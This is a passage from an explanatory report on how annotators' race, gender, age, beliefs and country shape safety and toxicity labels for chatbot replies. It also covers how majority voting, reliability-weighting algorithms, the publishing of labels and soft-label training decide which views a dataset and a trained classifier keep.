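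so the 8,050 ratings would say about as much about the group's average as 91 independent ones. Ignoring this makes chance differences between groups look certain. The ratings of one conversation are connected too, because everyone reacts to the same text.

Homan and colleagues therefore used *multilevel models*, which give each rater and each conversation a term of their own. In simplified form,

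u_ij = a + r_i + c_j + β₁X₁ + … + β_kX_k + e_ij

Here u_ij is how unsafe rater i finds conversation j, on a scale that isn't directly observed. The term a is a constant, r_i is the rater's general strictness, c_j is how unsafe people in general find the conversation, and e_ij is whatever is left over. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a given group and 0 otherwise, and its β is the effect of belonging. Two cut-off points on the scale separate "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". The model also multiplies two of the X's, so that the effect of being a woman can differ between East Asian and White raters.

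The models are Bayesian. They start with a wide range of plausible values for each effect and use the data to narrow it. This gives a 95% interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right. The interval stays wide for a group with few members, so readers can see how uncertain the estimate is.

### What race, gender and age changed

Homan and colleagues pooled both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They report effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a number above 1 means more "unsafe" ratings. (Their type of model does not convert exactly into odds, so the ratios are only a rough guide to size.)

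Age had the clearest effect, with older raters calling fewer conversations unsafe. The ratio for the trend from younger to older raters was 0.65, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.77. One passage of the paper gives the opposite direction, but its tables and discussion are consistent with this one. The lynching conversation went against the trend, which is an average over 1,340 conversations and need not hold for each one.

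The main finding about combined identities is that the gap between women and men varied with raters' race. Among White raters, the ratio for women compared with men was 1.27, meaning women called more conversations unsafe. The model multiplies that ratio by 0.465 for East Asian raters, which gives 0.59, so East Asian women called fewer conversations unsafe than East Asian men did. For South Asian raters it multiplies the ratio by 1.56, which gives 1.99, so South Asian women called more conversations unsafe than South Asian men did, and the gap was larger than among East Asian raters.

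| Term in the model | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men, White raters | 1.27 | 0.85 to 1.88 |
| Multiplier for East Asian women | 0.465 | 0.23 to 0.93 |
| Multiplier for South Asian women | 1.56 | 0.87 to 2.83 |

Of the model's 35 terms combining race with gender, age or education, only the one for East Asian women has an interval that excludes 1. With that many terms, one or two might stand out by chance. A second model, fitted to the conversations that experts had graded for severity, gave a similar estimate for East Asian women, but it used overlapping data. Homan and colleagues call the combined effects of race and gender strong, and the estimates are large but far from certain.

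They also conclude that race matters only in combination with other factors, but in their simpler model, which leaves out combinations, some racial groups did differ. Compared with White raters, South Asian raters had a ratio of 3.08 (2.17 to 4.39) and East Asian raters 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77), while Black raters, at 1.14 (0.78 to 1.70), did not clearly differ. In the model with combinations, the basic term for a race describes only men with a college degree in the first phase of data collection, so a weak result there does not mean that race has little effect overall. Many of the raters lived in India and the model has no term for country, so the South Asian result may partly reflect where people live.

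The most striking estimates were for the smallest groups. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts had graded benign to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 percentage points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters. The model also estimated that having no college education made Indigenous raters about three times as likely to say "unsafe". The interval for that estimate runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which is compatible with either a slight decrease or a very large increase.

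Most of the difference between raters remained after the models accounted for race, gender, age and education. The spread in raters' general strictness was 2.33 on the paper's scale before Homan and colleagues added any demographics, 2.46 with demographics entered separately, and 2.25 with demographics entered in combination. By another measure in the paper, demographics and the phase of data collection together accounted for 28 to 30% of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with how little the spread changed. By either measure, though, demographics leave much of the variation in ratings unexplained.

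### Beliefs as well as demographics

Annotators' beliefs may explain more. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless but contained swear words, and five were harmless and written in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The annotators then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including empathy, support for unrestricted speech, and racist beliefs. The researchers measured racist beliefs with statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment of minorities.

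The table shows how strongly three annotator traits correlated with ratings of offensiveness. A correlation of 0 means no connection, and a negative correlation means people with more of the trait tended to give lower ratings.

| Posts | Racist beliefs | Conservative politics | Traditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| African American English | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
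| Swearing | No clear link | 0.17 | 0.25 |

For the anti-Black posts, the annotators' own race mattered much less than their beliefs. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White annotators rated them 3.59. Racist beliefs accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation), compared with about 1% for race in this sample on an equivalent measure.

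The comparison somewhat overstates how well beliefs predict ratings. One of the anti-Black posts plays down anti-Black racism, and the racist-beliefs questionnaire measures denial of racial inequality, so the questionnaire and the rating task partly measure the same thing. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts and answered just one question per attitude. The link between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts was in the same direction but weaker.

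The table also shows that conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but swearing as more offensive. A single correction for strictness, as in the scale that Kennedy and colleagues built, would not account for this, because the same person is strict about one kind of post and lenient about another.

Sap and colleagues predicted that White annotators would find posts in African American English more offensive than Black annotators would, but found no significant difference. In the second study, however, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist. Developers who want to avoid wrongly flagging the dialect may therefore find that adding Black annotators helps less than they expect. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak the dialect or understand that its typical words are not toxic in themselves.

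Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. This could mean that the detector reflects one group's view of what counts as toxic. However, the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they call the comparison a pilot.

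### Twenty-one countries

All of Sap and colleagues' annotators were American. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. Each person rated 40 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment, or at least 24 in all. Half of the participants read a definition of "extremely offensive" and the other half used their own. Davani and colleagues deliberately chose many comments likely to divide people, so the amount of disagreement in the dataset is not typical of online comments.

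Participants also answered 36 questions about their moral values, such as how much they care about loyalty, authority, purity or equal treatment. Davani and colleagues sorted them into six clusters by their answers. The regions were unevenly spread across the clusters, but the clusters did not simply match regions, because people in one country can hold quite different values. Davani and colleagues report substantial differences between regions in what people found offensive, which they link to individual moral values. Labels from China, Brazil and Egypt stood out.

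People could also answer that they did not understand a comment. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. This is odd because the comments were in English. Perhaps people in some regions are more willing to admit confusion, while others guess. Researchers commonly discard these answers, as Davani and colleagues did for their later analyses, which removes a larger share of some groups' answers than of others'.

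D3CODE's annotators came from 21 countries but don't represent those countries' populations, because all of them belonged to an online survey panel and reported reading and writing English well. Three labels per region are little evidence of how people there judge any one comment, but the labels provide useful evidence across thousands of comments.

### From a group's average to a person's label

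The *ecological fallacy* is drawing conclusions about individuals from their group's average. Even if White annotators are on average more likely to mark African American English as toxic, a particular White annotator may not be. In annotation, the fallacy would be to recruit one woman, or one person over 50, and treat that person's label as the view of women or older people.

A difference between groups can be real and still be a poor guide to how any one person will label. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 45% of one and 35% of the other call a reply unsafe. With 1,000 people from each, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. Recruiting only from the first group instead of only from the second would also raise the share of "unsafe" labels in the dataset by ten percentage points.

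Knowing which of the two groups a person belongs to does not improve a guess at that person's label. The best guess is "safe" for both groups, and it is right 55% of the time for the first and 65% for the second. That averages to 60%, the same as guessing "safe" without knowing the group. Group membership accounts for 0.05² / (0.4 × 0.6), or about 1%, of the variation in labels.

Knowing an annotator's group helps more in predicting their label when the gap between groups is larger. In the example from the first section, 80% of a community and 30% of everyone else call a reply unsafe, and knowing who belongs to the community raises correct guesses from 60% to 72%. For the lynching conversation, knowing whether a rater is Black or White raises correct guesses about who said "unsafe" from 52% to 67%. Sap and colleagues found a smaller gap between Black and White annotators. If the ratings roughly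 follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give anti-Black posts a higher rating than a randomly chosen White annotator about 58% of the time.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict individual annotators' labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. The basic model had one shared part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, so that all women, for instance, shared one. A third kept the group layers but randomly shuffled annotators between the groups.

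The real groups did no better than the random ones. For women, the F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones, was 62.2 for the basic model, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men, it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. None of the differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation were statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against demographics than it first appears. The basic model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, and someone who knows how Maria labelled twenty comments gains little from also learning that she is a woman. The test also used one attribute at a time and comments on many subjects. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that group membership can still be a useful starting point for predicting what someone will do.

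In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations, and gave it each annotator's age, gender, race and education together. These attributes improved the model's predictions when it had seen other labels from the same annotators. But an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the ID number didn't help further. The attributes hardly helped with annotators the model hadn't seen before.

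The improvement was concentrated among annotators whose combination of attributes nobody else in the test data shared. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, those attributes identify her. For annotators with common combinations, the gains were small and inconsistent. The model had mostly learned to recognise individuals, and had learned little about how women or older people label.

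*Beyond Demographics* cites a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein that found the opposite. In that study, demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while raters' ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in datasets or model design may explain the conflict. The amount of data could also matter, because the part of DICES they used has only 104 raters. Once some are set aside for testing, the training data includes very few people with any given combination of attributes.

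Homan and colleagues asked whether groups differ on average, while Orlikowski's two teams asked whether group membership predicts a person's label. Both sides can be right about what they measured, because groups can differ on average even when membership does not predict a person's label, as the example with 45% and 35% shows. The objection is therefore a decisive reason not to use demographics as a substitute for asking people, for example by telling a language model to answer as a Black woman would. It does not show that a developer can ignore who is in the annotator pool.

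### Overlapping identities

One reply to the objection is that single categories are too crude. Sirotkina, whose study of political images the first section mentioned, argues that most datasets record attributes one at a time, although political judgement depends on how they overlap. A young Democrat and an old Democrat, for example, may see the same image differently. She used about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 images by 5,575 American adults to train models that predict from an image alone whether two groups will rate it differently. The models covered 112 pairs of groups, many of which combined party or ideology with age, gender, education, income or ethnicity.

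Politics gave the clearest signal. On a strict measure of accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%, the models scored 69% at distinguishing Democrats from Republicans, 79% for liberals from conservatives, and 82% for Democratic women from Republican women. They scored between 50% and 58% on demographic groups alone, such as women and men. A more complex model that also used individual ratings raised this to 69% for age and 62% for gender, but found no signal for income.

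Part of the problem was noise in the measured gender gaps. When Sirotkina randomly split the respondents in half and measured the gap between groups on each image in both halves, the two sets of measurements correlated at 0.74 for party but only 0.20 for gender. The gender gap also changed direction with the subject. Women gave higher ratings than men to 76% of the images about guns, while men gave higher ratings to 78% of those about LGBTQ+ issues. Such gaps partly cancel out when averaged over all subjects, so a study that reports one overall gender effect can miss substantial differences on particular subjects.

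These results only partly support the claim about overlapping identities. The jump from 69% to 82% suggests that the party divide is easier to predict among women than in general, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the models used a separate definition of a "divisive" image for each pair of groups. Most comparisons within a party, such as Democratic women against Democratic men, showed little. The 2025 test by Orlikowski and colleagues had already combined four attributes without much success. Political identity, the strongest predictor in Sirotkina's data, is closer to a belief than to a demographic trait, which fits what Sap and colleagues found.

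Sirotkina cites an estimate that detecting how two attributes interact takes roughly sixteen times as many people as detecting the effect of one. This helps explain the wide intervals in Homan and colleagues' results, and it is why she did not attempt combinations of three attributes.

### What this means for recruiting annotators

The evidence supports recruiting a broad pool of annotators when the aim is to learn how a population sees something. Labels shift with annotators' age, country, politics and moral values, so a narrow pool would build one group's perspective into the dataset without anyone noticing. Homan and colleagues recommend large pools with recorded demographics. Where money is short, they recommend having each person rate fewer items so that more people can rate each one. However, having fewer labels per person makes it harder to tell a careless annotator from one with unusual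 views.

Who is recruited probably matters most when the items concern a particular group. Both papers by Orlikowski's teams cite a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues, who found that LGBTQ people tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than others do. They also cite work by Biester and colleagues, who found no significant differences between men and women on four tasks that were more general. It is therefore worth recruiting many members of a community to label comments about it, but there is little reason to expect that gender quotas would change part-of-speech labels.

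However, each group needs more than a few annotators. Three older annotators cannot show how older people see an item, because older people differ so much from one another, and collecting more labels from the same three does not make them more representative. (The section on test scores discusses how many raters a safety test needs.) It makes sense to ask about relevant beliefs as well as demographics, because a pool balanced by race and gender can still be mostly liberal. In Sap and colleagues' first study, 59% of the annotators were liberal, even though the researchers had recruited for political diversity.

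A pool of annotators that reflects the whole range of public opinion will include people who see nothing wrong with anti-Black posts. Their labels are sincere and probably consistent, so quality checks should not remove them as careless. Some developers of hate speech datasets have avoided this problem by recruiting annotators for their liberal views, which means choosing whose standard to apply. That choice may well be reasonable for a company that wants to protect the targets of abuse, but the labels no longer represent public opinion.

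## How choosing annotators and combining their votes creates bias

Even when developers recruit annotators with a broad range of views, their other choices can keep some of those views out of the dataset. They choose how to word the question, how many people see each item, how to combine the answers and what to publish. Each choice can hide an item's label distribution or move it away from the one the whole public would give.

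### Recruiting the annotators

In the running example, one fifth of the public belongs to the community that the chatbot's reply concerns, and 40% of the public calls the reply unsafe. If only 5% of the annotator pool belongs to the community, the expected share falls to

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.325,

or about 33%, although nobody has changed their mind. If community members made up more than 40% of the pool, most annotators would say "unsafe", and a large panel would store the opposite label.

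Annotator pools are often skewed. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often white than the US population. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies set their models' values, reports that the people who compared chatbot answers for a 2022 Anthropic project all lived in the United States. Of these, 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree.

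Some of the selection is unintentional. Munir and colleagues point out that most annotation tools need a desktop computer, while about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone. They also cite a study in which 42% of experiments dropped minorities during data cleaning because the groups were small.

A dataset can have many labels from only a few people, as DICES does. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) analysed a hate speech dataset with 86,529 labels from 18 annotators, or about 4,800 each.

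### Putting the question

The share of people who call something hateful depends partly on the form they fill in. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), American members of an online survey panel labeled tweets using five versions of the same form. The version changed both the percentage of tweets they marked as hateful or offensive and the predictions of models trained on their labels. One possible reason is the order of the answers, since the button for hate speech came first in a list. The 40% in the running example is therefore specific to the form the public was given.

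Pay can also push answers in one direction. Munir and colleagues describe workers who guess what the client wants to hear because they fear they won't be paid for an unwelcome answer. Machine-suggested labels can have a similar effect. Suppose the form shows "safe" as a suggested answer for the reply and half the annotators accept it without thinking. The share of "unsafe" labels then falls from 40% to 20%. Hiring more annotators would not help, because they would see the same suggestion.

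### Deciding how many people answer

Suppose now that developers draw annotators at random from the whole public and ask a neutral question. A panel of three stores "unsafe" if at least two of its members choose that label, which has a probability of

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352.

The same calculation for other panel sizes gives the following figures.

| Annotators per item | Panel stores "unsafe" | Panel has no community member | Community members are the majority |
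|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 35% | 51% | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 33% | 6% |
| 101 | 2% | Almost never | Almost never |

With three annotators, the stored label depends largely on chance. A panel with no community members votes "unsafe" 22% of the time, a panel with one does so 43% of the time, and a panel with two does so 74% of the time. Two separate panels of three would store different labels for the same reply 46% of the time, compared with 4% for two panels of 101.

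Larger panels therefore reduce sampling noise, but they also make each stored label more likely to match the majority's view. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 replies that all divide the public in this way. With one annotator per reply, about 400 of the stored labels would be "unsafe". Any single label would be unreliable, but the 1,000 labels together would roughly match the public's split. Majority votes would produce about 350 "unsafe" labels with panels of three, and about 20 with panels of 101. Training on the labels from panels of 101 would give a model almost no evidence that two fifths of the public objects.

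Voting, rather than the number of annotators, causes this loss. If developers keep the vote counts, a larger panel gives a better estimate of the 40%. The typical error of that estimate (its standard error) is 28 percentage points with three annotators and 5 with 101.

Chance also complicates comparisons between annotator pools. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with domain experts who judged the same chatbot answers in two datasets. The two pools' majority labels differed on 23.6% of items in one dataset and 30.5% in the other. Among items that needed no tie-breaking, the pools chose opposite winners about 9% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance rather than expertise, because two small panels from a single pool would also differ on some items. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need to know how often such panels disagree.

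In her 2023 lecture, Aroyo compared panel sizes using the DICES conversations that every rater had rated. According to AIhub's report, 123 raters split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on about 20% of the 350 conversations. The share of these ambiguous conversations was between 35% and 23% with panels of 20 to 50 raters, and around 40% or more with fewer than 20.

Much of the extra ambiguity in small panels is probably chance. Suppose 30% of people consider a conversation unsafe, and it counts as ambiguous when 40% to 60% of a panel call it unsafe. A panel of ten would wrongly make it look ambiguous 34% of the time, and a panel of 123 only about 1% of the time. The remaining 20% in Aroyo's data is better evidence of real division. However, people can still disagree about a conversation that no longer looks ambiguous. In the example, the large panel would show a clear majority for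 "safe", although 30% of people consider the conversation unsafe.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A plain vote gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. Developers could give careful people more weight, but they usually have no answer key to show who is careful. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where the patient's true response may be unknown. Their algorithm estimates the truth and the annotators' error rates together:

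1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and estimate each annotator's error rates. There is a separate rate for each kind of mistake, such as saying "unsafe" when the truth is "safe".
3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

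π_k × P₁(k) × P₂(k) × … × P_M(k)

Here π_k is the estimated share of all items whose true label is k. P₁(k) is the estimated probability that the first annotator would give the label they gave if the true label were k, and P₂(k) through P_M(k) are the same probabilities for the other annotators. If an annotator says "unsafe" for 95% of truly unsafe items and 5% of safe ones, their "unsafe" label multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe by 95/5 = 19. Someone who answers at random says "unsafe" equally often in both cases, so their label multiplies the odds by 1 and has no effect.

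A later variant called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, and another called MACE estimates how often each annotator answers without doing the task.

Dawid and Skene's algorithm works well when each item has one right answer and annotators make different mistakes. In a simulation for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), five of the twelve annotators were experts, five were mediocre and two were wrong more often than right. The algorithm recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. Without the two worst annotators, its advantage was still 3.0 to 3.5 points.

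The algorithm can also help with real annotators. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, tested several methods on six datasets with expert-confirmed answers. The algorithm raised the F1 score from the majority vote's 0.81 to 0.84 on photographs of animal species that look alike, and from 0.69 to 0.77 on music genres. Separate error rates are useful because one person may keep confusing two species while identifying the rest correctly.

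### Why a consistent dissenter looks unreliable

The algorithm assumes that each item has one true label, so it treats all disagreement as error. Suppose five people label the same 100 replies. Three are careful outsiders, one is a careless outsider, and one is a careful member of the community. The four careful people agree on 70 replies, labeling half of them safe and half unsafe. The other 30 contain a hint that the community member finds threatening and the careful outsiders find harmless. The careless outsider's labels match those of the careful outsiders except for 20 mistakes, spread evenly over safe and unsafe replies.

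The three careful outsiders win every vote, so step 1 marks 65 replies as safe and 35 as unsafe. In step 2, the careful outsiders match this supposed truth on all 100 replies, the careless outsider on 80, and the community member on only 70. The next round gives the same result, so the algorithm stops.

| Annotator | Says "unsafe" when the estimated truth is "unsafe" | Says "unsafe" when the estimated truth is "safe" | An "unsafe" label multiplies the odds by |
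|---|---|---|---|
| Careless outsider | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Community member | 100% | 46% | 2.2 |

The algorithm therefore gives the careless person's "unsafe" more weight than the community member's. The community member's "safe" labels keep their full weight, so the algorithm discounts only the warnings that developers may have recruited this person to give. It would also discount a lone expert's labels if everyone else shared a misconception. If the community member had misunderstood the guidelines, though, the discount would be correct.

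*NUTMEG*, which presents a model that allows for consistent differences between groups, tested the problem in a simulation with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels, and on some items the two groups had opposite true opinions. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's algorithm, MACE and two other methods recovered the majority's opinion well, but they got the minority's opinion wrong more often as the share of divisive items grew. This is unavoidable because a single label can't match two opposite opinions.

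*NUTMEG*'s estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the reliability assigned in the simulation, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Someone using MACE could therefore mistake reliable annotators for unreliable ones.

*NUTMEG* assumes that each group has one right answer per item. A simulation can easily satisfy this assumption, but real groups disagree internally, as the DICES ratings showed. The method also needs enough people from each group. When the minority made up 30% of the simulated annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinion 92% of the time, but when it made up 10%, even fifteen labels per item were not enough.

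The underlying mistake, which Munir and colleagues call the "noisy sensor" fallacy, is that developers treat people as faulty instruments that all measure the same thing. This criticism applies to questions about offence and safety, but not to the animal photographs. Wullschleger and colleagues, who work on such methods, similarly warn that estimates of annotators' ability may be biased against those with valid minority views.

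### Whose views the vote leaves out

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how closely individual annotators agreed with the voted label in three datasets, which covered hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. They used Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. For joy, the vote represented most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, which is very low agreement. More than 450 of the 1,481 annotators who judged whether texts were positive also had a kappa below 0.3.

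Some of these people may have been careless, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared demographic groups in the sentiment data. Agreement with the vote averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The differences between men and women, and between liberals, moderates and conservatives, were not statistically significant.

The racial gap is small compared with the differences between individuals. Agreement had a standard deviation of about 0.26 within each group, so if it roughly follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would agree with the vote more than a randomly chosen Black annotator would about 55% of the time. The evidence for the gap is also fairly weak. It was the only significant result among three comparisons, and the reported test implies about 2,390 data points, although the dataset has 1,481 annotators.

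Munir and colleagues make the stronger claim that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. Prabhakaran and colleagues' results modestly support the part about race but don't support the part about gender. Munir and colleagues also cite Jury Learning, a system that lets developers choose the demographic make-up of a simulated jury. Changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

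An average over a whole dataset may hide the most important cases, where a statement targets a particular group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, studied these cases in a dataset with five annotators per comment. Members of the targeted group are often a small minority of the annotators, so the others can easily outvote them. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue that the targeted group's opinion deserves special attention because its members would suffer the harm and usually know the most about it.

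One model identified the group that a comment targets, and another predicted how a given annotator would rate the comment from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (very offensive). A baseline model that used only the text had an error of 0.49 points when predicting the average rating of all annotators, but 0.76 for the average rating of the targeted group. Part of that gap is expected, because the average of one or two people is harder to predict than the average of five. Adding the annotators' demographics and their answers to questions about their online experiences reduced the error for the targeted group by 22%, to 0.59. It also reduced the error for individual annotators in general by 22% and the error for the amount of disagreement on a comment by 33%.

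These results show that knowing who answered helps to predict the targeted group's ratings. Despite the paper's title, they don't show how often the majority is wrong, because that depends on whose opinion should count. The system also sometimes misidentifies the target. In a check of 100 comments, the groups it named were exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein suggest using it to flag comments for human moderators or for more labels from the group concerned, but warn against replacing those people with it.

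### The case for voting

Voting is fast, cheap and easy to explain. It requires no information about the annotators and no decision about whose dissent is valid. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge its long history as a democratic way to combine opinions. A vote at least treats everyone on the panel equally, whereas someone who gives extra weight to a particular community has to justify that choice.

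It also protects against careless work. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote is right 90% of the time with three annotators and 94% with five. The same arithmetic reduced "unsafe" from 40% to 2% in the running example, which would be an excellent result if the 40% had clicked the wrong button.

The data with known answers support this defence. In five of the six datasets that Wullschleger and colleagues used, the majority vote was more accurate than the average annotator. For the lookalike animals, the vote was right 81% of the time, compared with 66% for the average annotator. The exception was music genres, where the vote was right 70% of the time and the average annotator was right 73% of the time.

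A majority vote may be more accurate than any of the experts who cast it, even when it differs from every one of them. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile describe a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 medical images. No expert agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images, and they conclude that the majority represented the experts poorly. But a diagnosis is meant to identify what is wrong with the patient, and if each expert makes some mistakes, an accurate vote should differ from all of them.

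Voting also gives a model one clear standard to learn, but *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that voted labels may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the guidelines call a reply unsafe if it refers to the community and is also demeaning. Anna thinks both conditions hold, so she labels the reply unsafe. Ben thinks it refers to the community but isn't demeaning, and Carla thinks it is demeaning but refers to someone else, so they both label it safe. Although each annotator followed the guidelines, the dataset records, by two votes to one on each label, that the reply refers to the community, is demeaning and is safe, a combination the guidelines rule out.

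A simple compromise is to store a label only when a large majority agrees. If four of five annotators must agree, the reply in the running example would get "safe" 34% of the time, "unsafe" 9% of the time and no label 58% of the time. Developers could then collect more labels for the undecided items. If they deleted those items instead, the dataset would contain only the easy cases.

### Publishing more than the vote

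Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which developers publish labels. Suppose two of five annotators called the reply unsafe, and both belong to the community.

| Published data | What a user of the dataset can learn |
|---|---|
| Voted label | The reply is "safe" |
| Label distribution | Two of five people disagreed |
| Each person's label, under an anonymous number | Whether the same two people also disagreed on other items |
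| Each person's label and background | Both of them belong to the community |

The first level is the most common. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that developers publish individual labels, include annotators' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly, and document how they recruited annotators and assigned items to them. Users can still take a vote from individual labels, but they can't recover those labels if only the voted label is published.

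The main expense is collecting enough labels, since publishing those that developers already have costs little. To get an average of three community members per reply by random recruitment, developers would need 15 annotators for each reply. At an assumed price of 10 cents per label, 10,000 replies would cost $15,000, compared with $3,000 for a panel of three. Recruiting three members and three other people for each reply would cost $6,000, plus any extra cost of finding the members. Developers would then have to give the members' average a weight of one fifth when estimating the view of the whole public. Recruiting this way also gives a small group more work, which Fleisig and colleagues warn may be an unfair burden if its members get little benefit from the resulting model.

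The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. In the data that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein used, more than 91% of the distinct sets of answers about background and online habits belonged to only one annotator, so they pointed to a single person even without a name. A colleague who knows a few facts about an annotator might be able to find their entry and learn their political views or sexual orientation, if the file includes them. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein add that in a country that persecutes a group, its members may be in danger if they identify themselves at all.

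Asking annotators fewer questions helps protect their privacy, and three pieces of information (race, social media use and whether the person thinks toxic posts are a problem) predicted ratings about as well as the full set of demographic questions. Developers can also publish results by group instead of by person, but a group with two members offers little anonymity. The usual solution is to merge or drop small groups, which removes some of the people whose views the vote was already likely to miss. When Prabhakaran and colleagues compared demographic groups, they left out every group with fewer than 50 annotators, including the two people who identified as Middle Eastern, because there was too little data.

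## Training classifiers when annotators disagree

Developers who have kept all the annotators' labels still have to decide how to train on them. If 40% of the public calls a chatbot reply unsafe, developers can train on the majority label "safe", on the 60 to 40 split, or on each annotator's label along with who gave it. Their choice determines which answer training rewards.

### What the penalty rewards

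Most classifiers learn by reducing a penalty called *cross-entropy*:

L = −Σ p_k × ln(q_k)

Here p_k is the share that the training data gives to label k, and q_k is the probability that the model gives to it. The voted label sets p to 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", so the penalty is −ln(q_safe). With the soft label it is

L = −0.6 × ln(q_safe) − 0.4 × ln(q_unsafe).

| Model's probability of "unsafe" | Penalty with the voted label | Penalty with the soft label |
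|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.75 |

With the voted label, the penalty keeps falling as the model approaches certainty that the reply is safe, while with the soft label it is lowest at exactly 40%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) splits the soft-label penalty into two parts. One is the entropy of the annotators' labels, 0.673 nats for this reply, which no model can reduce. The other is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' shares and is zero only when the two match.

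In practice, a model learns from many similar replies. If it can't tell them apart, it learns how often the panels voted "unsafe", which in the previous section was 35% of the time for panels of three and 2% for panels of 101. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a general version of this for a simple type of classifier. A model trained on majority votes learns roughly how likely a majority of the panel is to choose a label, so it becomes more confident as developers add annotators, even if opinions stay the same.

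### Training on one label at a time

Developers can reach the soft-label target without using soft labels. If six of ten annotators say "safe" and four say "unsafe", they can show the model the reply ten times, once with each label. The average penalty is then

[6 × −ln(q_safe) + 4 × −ln(q_unsafe)] / 10,

which is the soft-label penalty again. They can also draw one of the ten labels at random in each round of training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that the expected penalty is the same in that case. When the model is at 40%, an "unsafe" label pushes its score for "unsafe" up by 0.6 and a "safe" label pushes it down by 0.4. The first happens 40% of the time and the second 60%, so the pushes cancel out (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6 × 0.4). However, if developers enter every label as a separate example, an item with ten labels counts ten times as much as an item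 with one, unless they correct for this.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested random draws on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. They measured the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and people's labels on new photographs. It was 0.73 after training on voted labels and 0.51 after training on either soft labels or random draws, while accuracy stayed at 86% to 87%. Label smoothing, a common technique that blurs every voted label by the same amount, lowered the cross-entropy only to 0.63. When they shuffled the label distributions between photographs, accuracy fell to 12%, so the benefit depends on each photograph having its own distribution.

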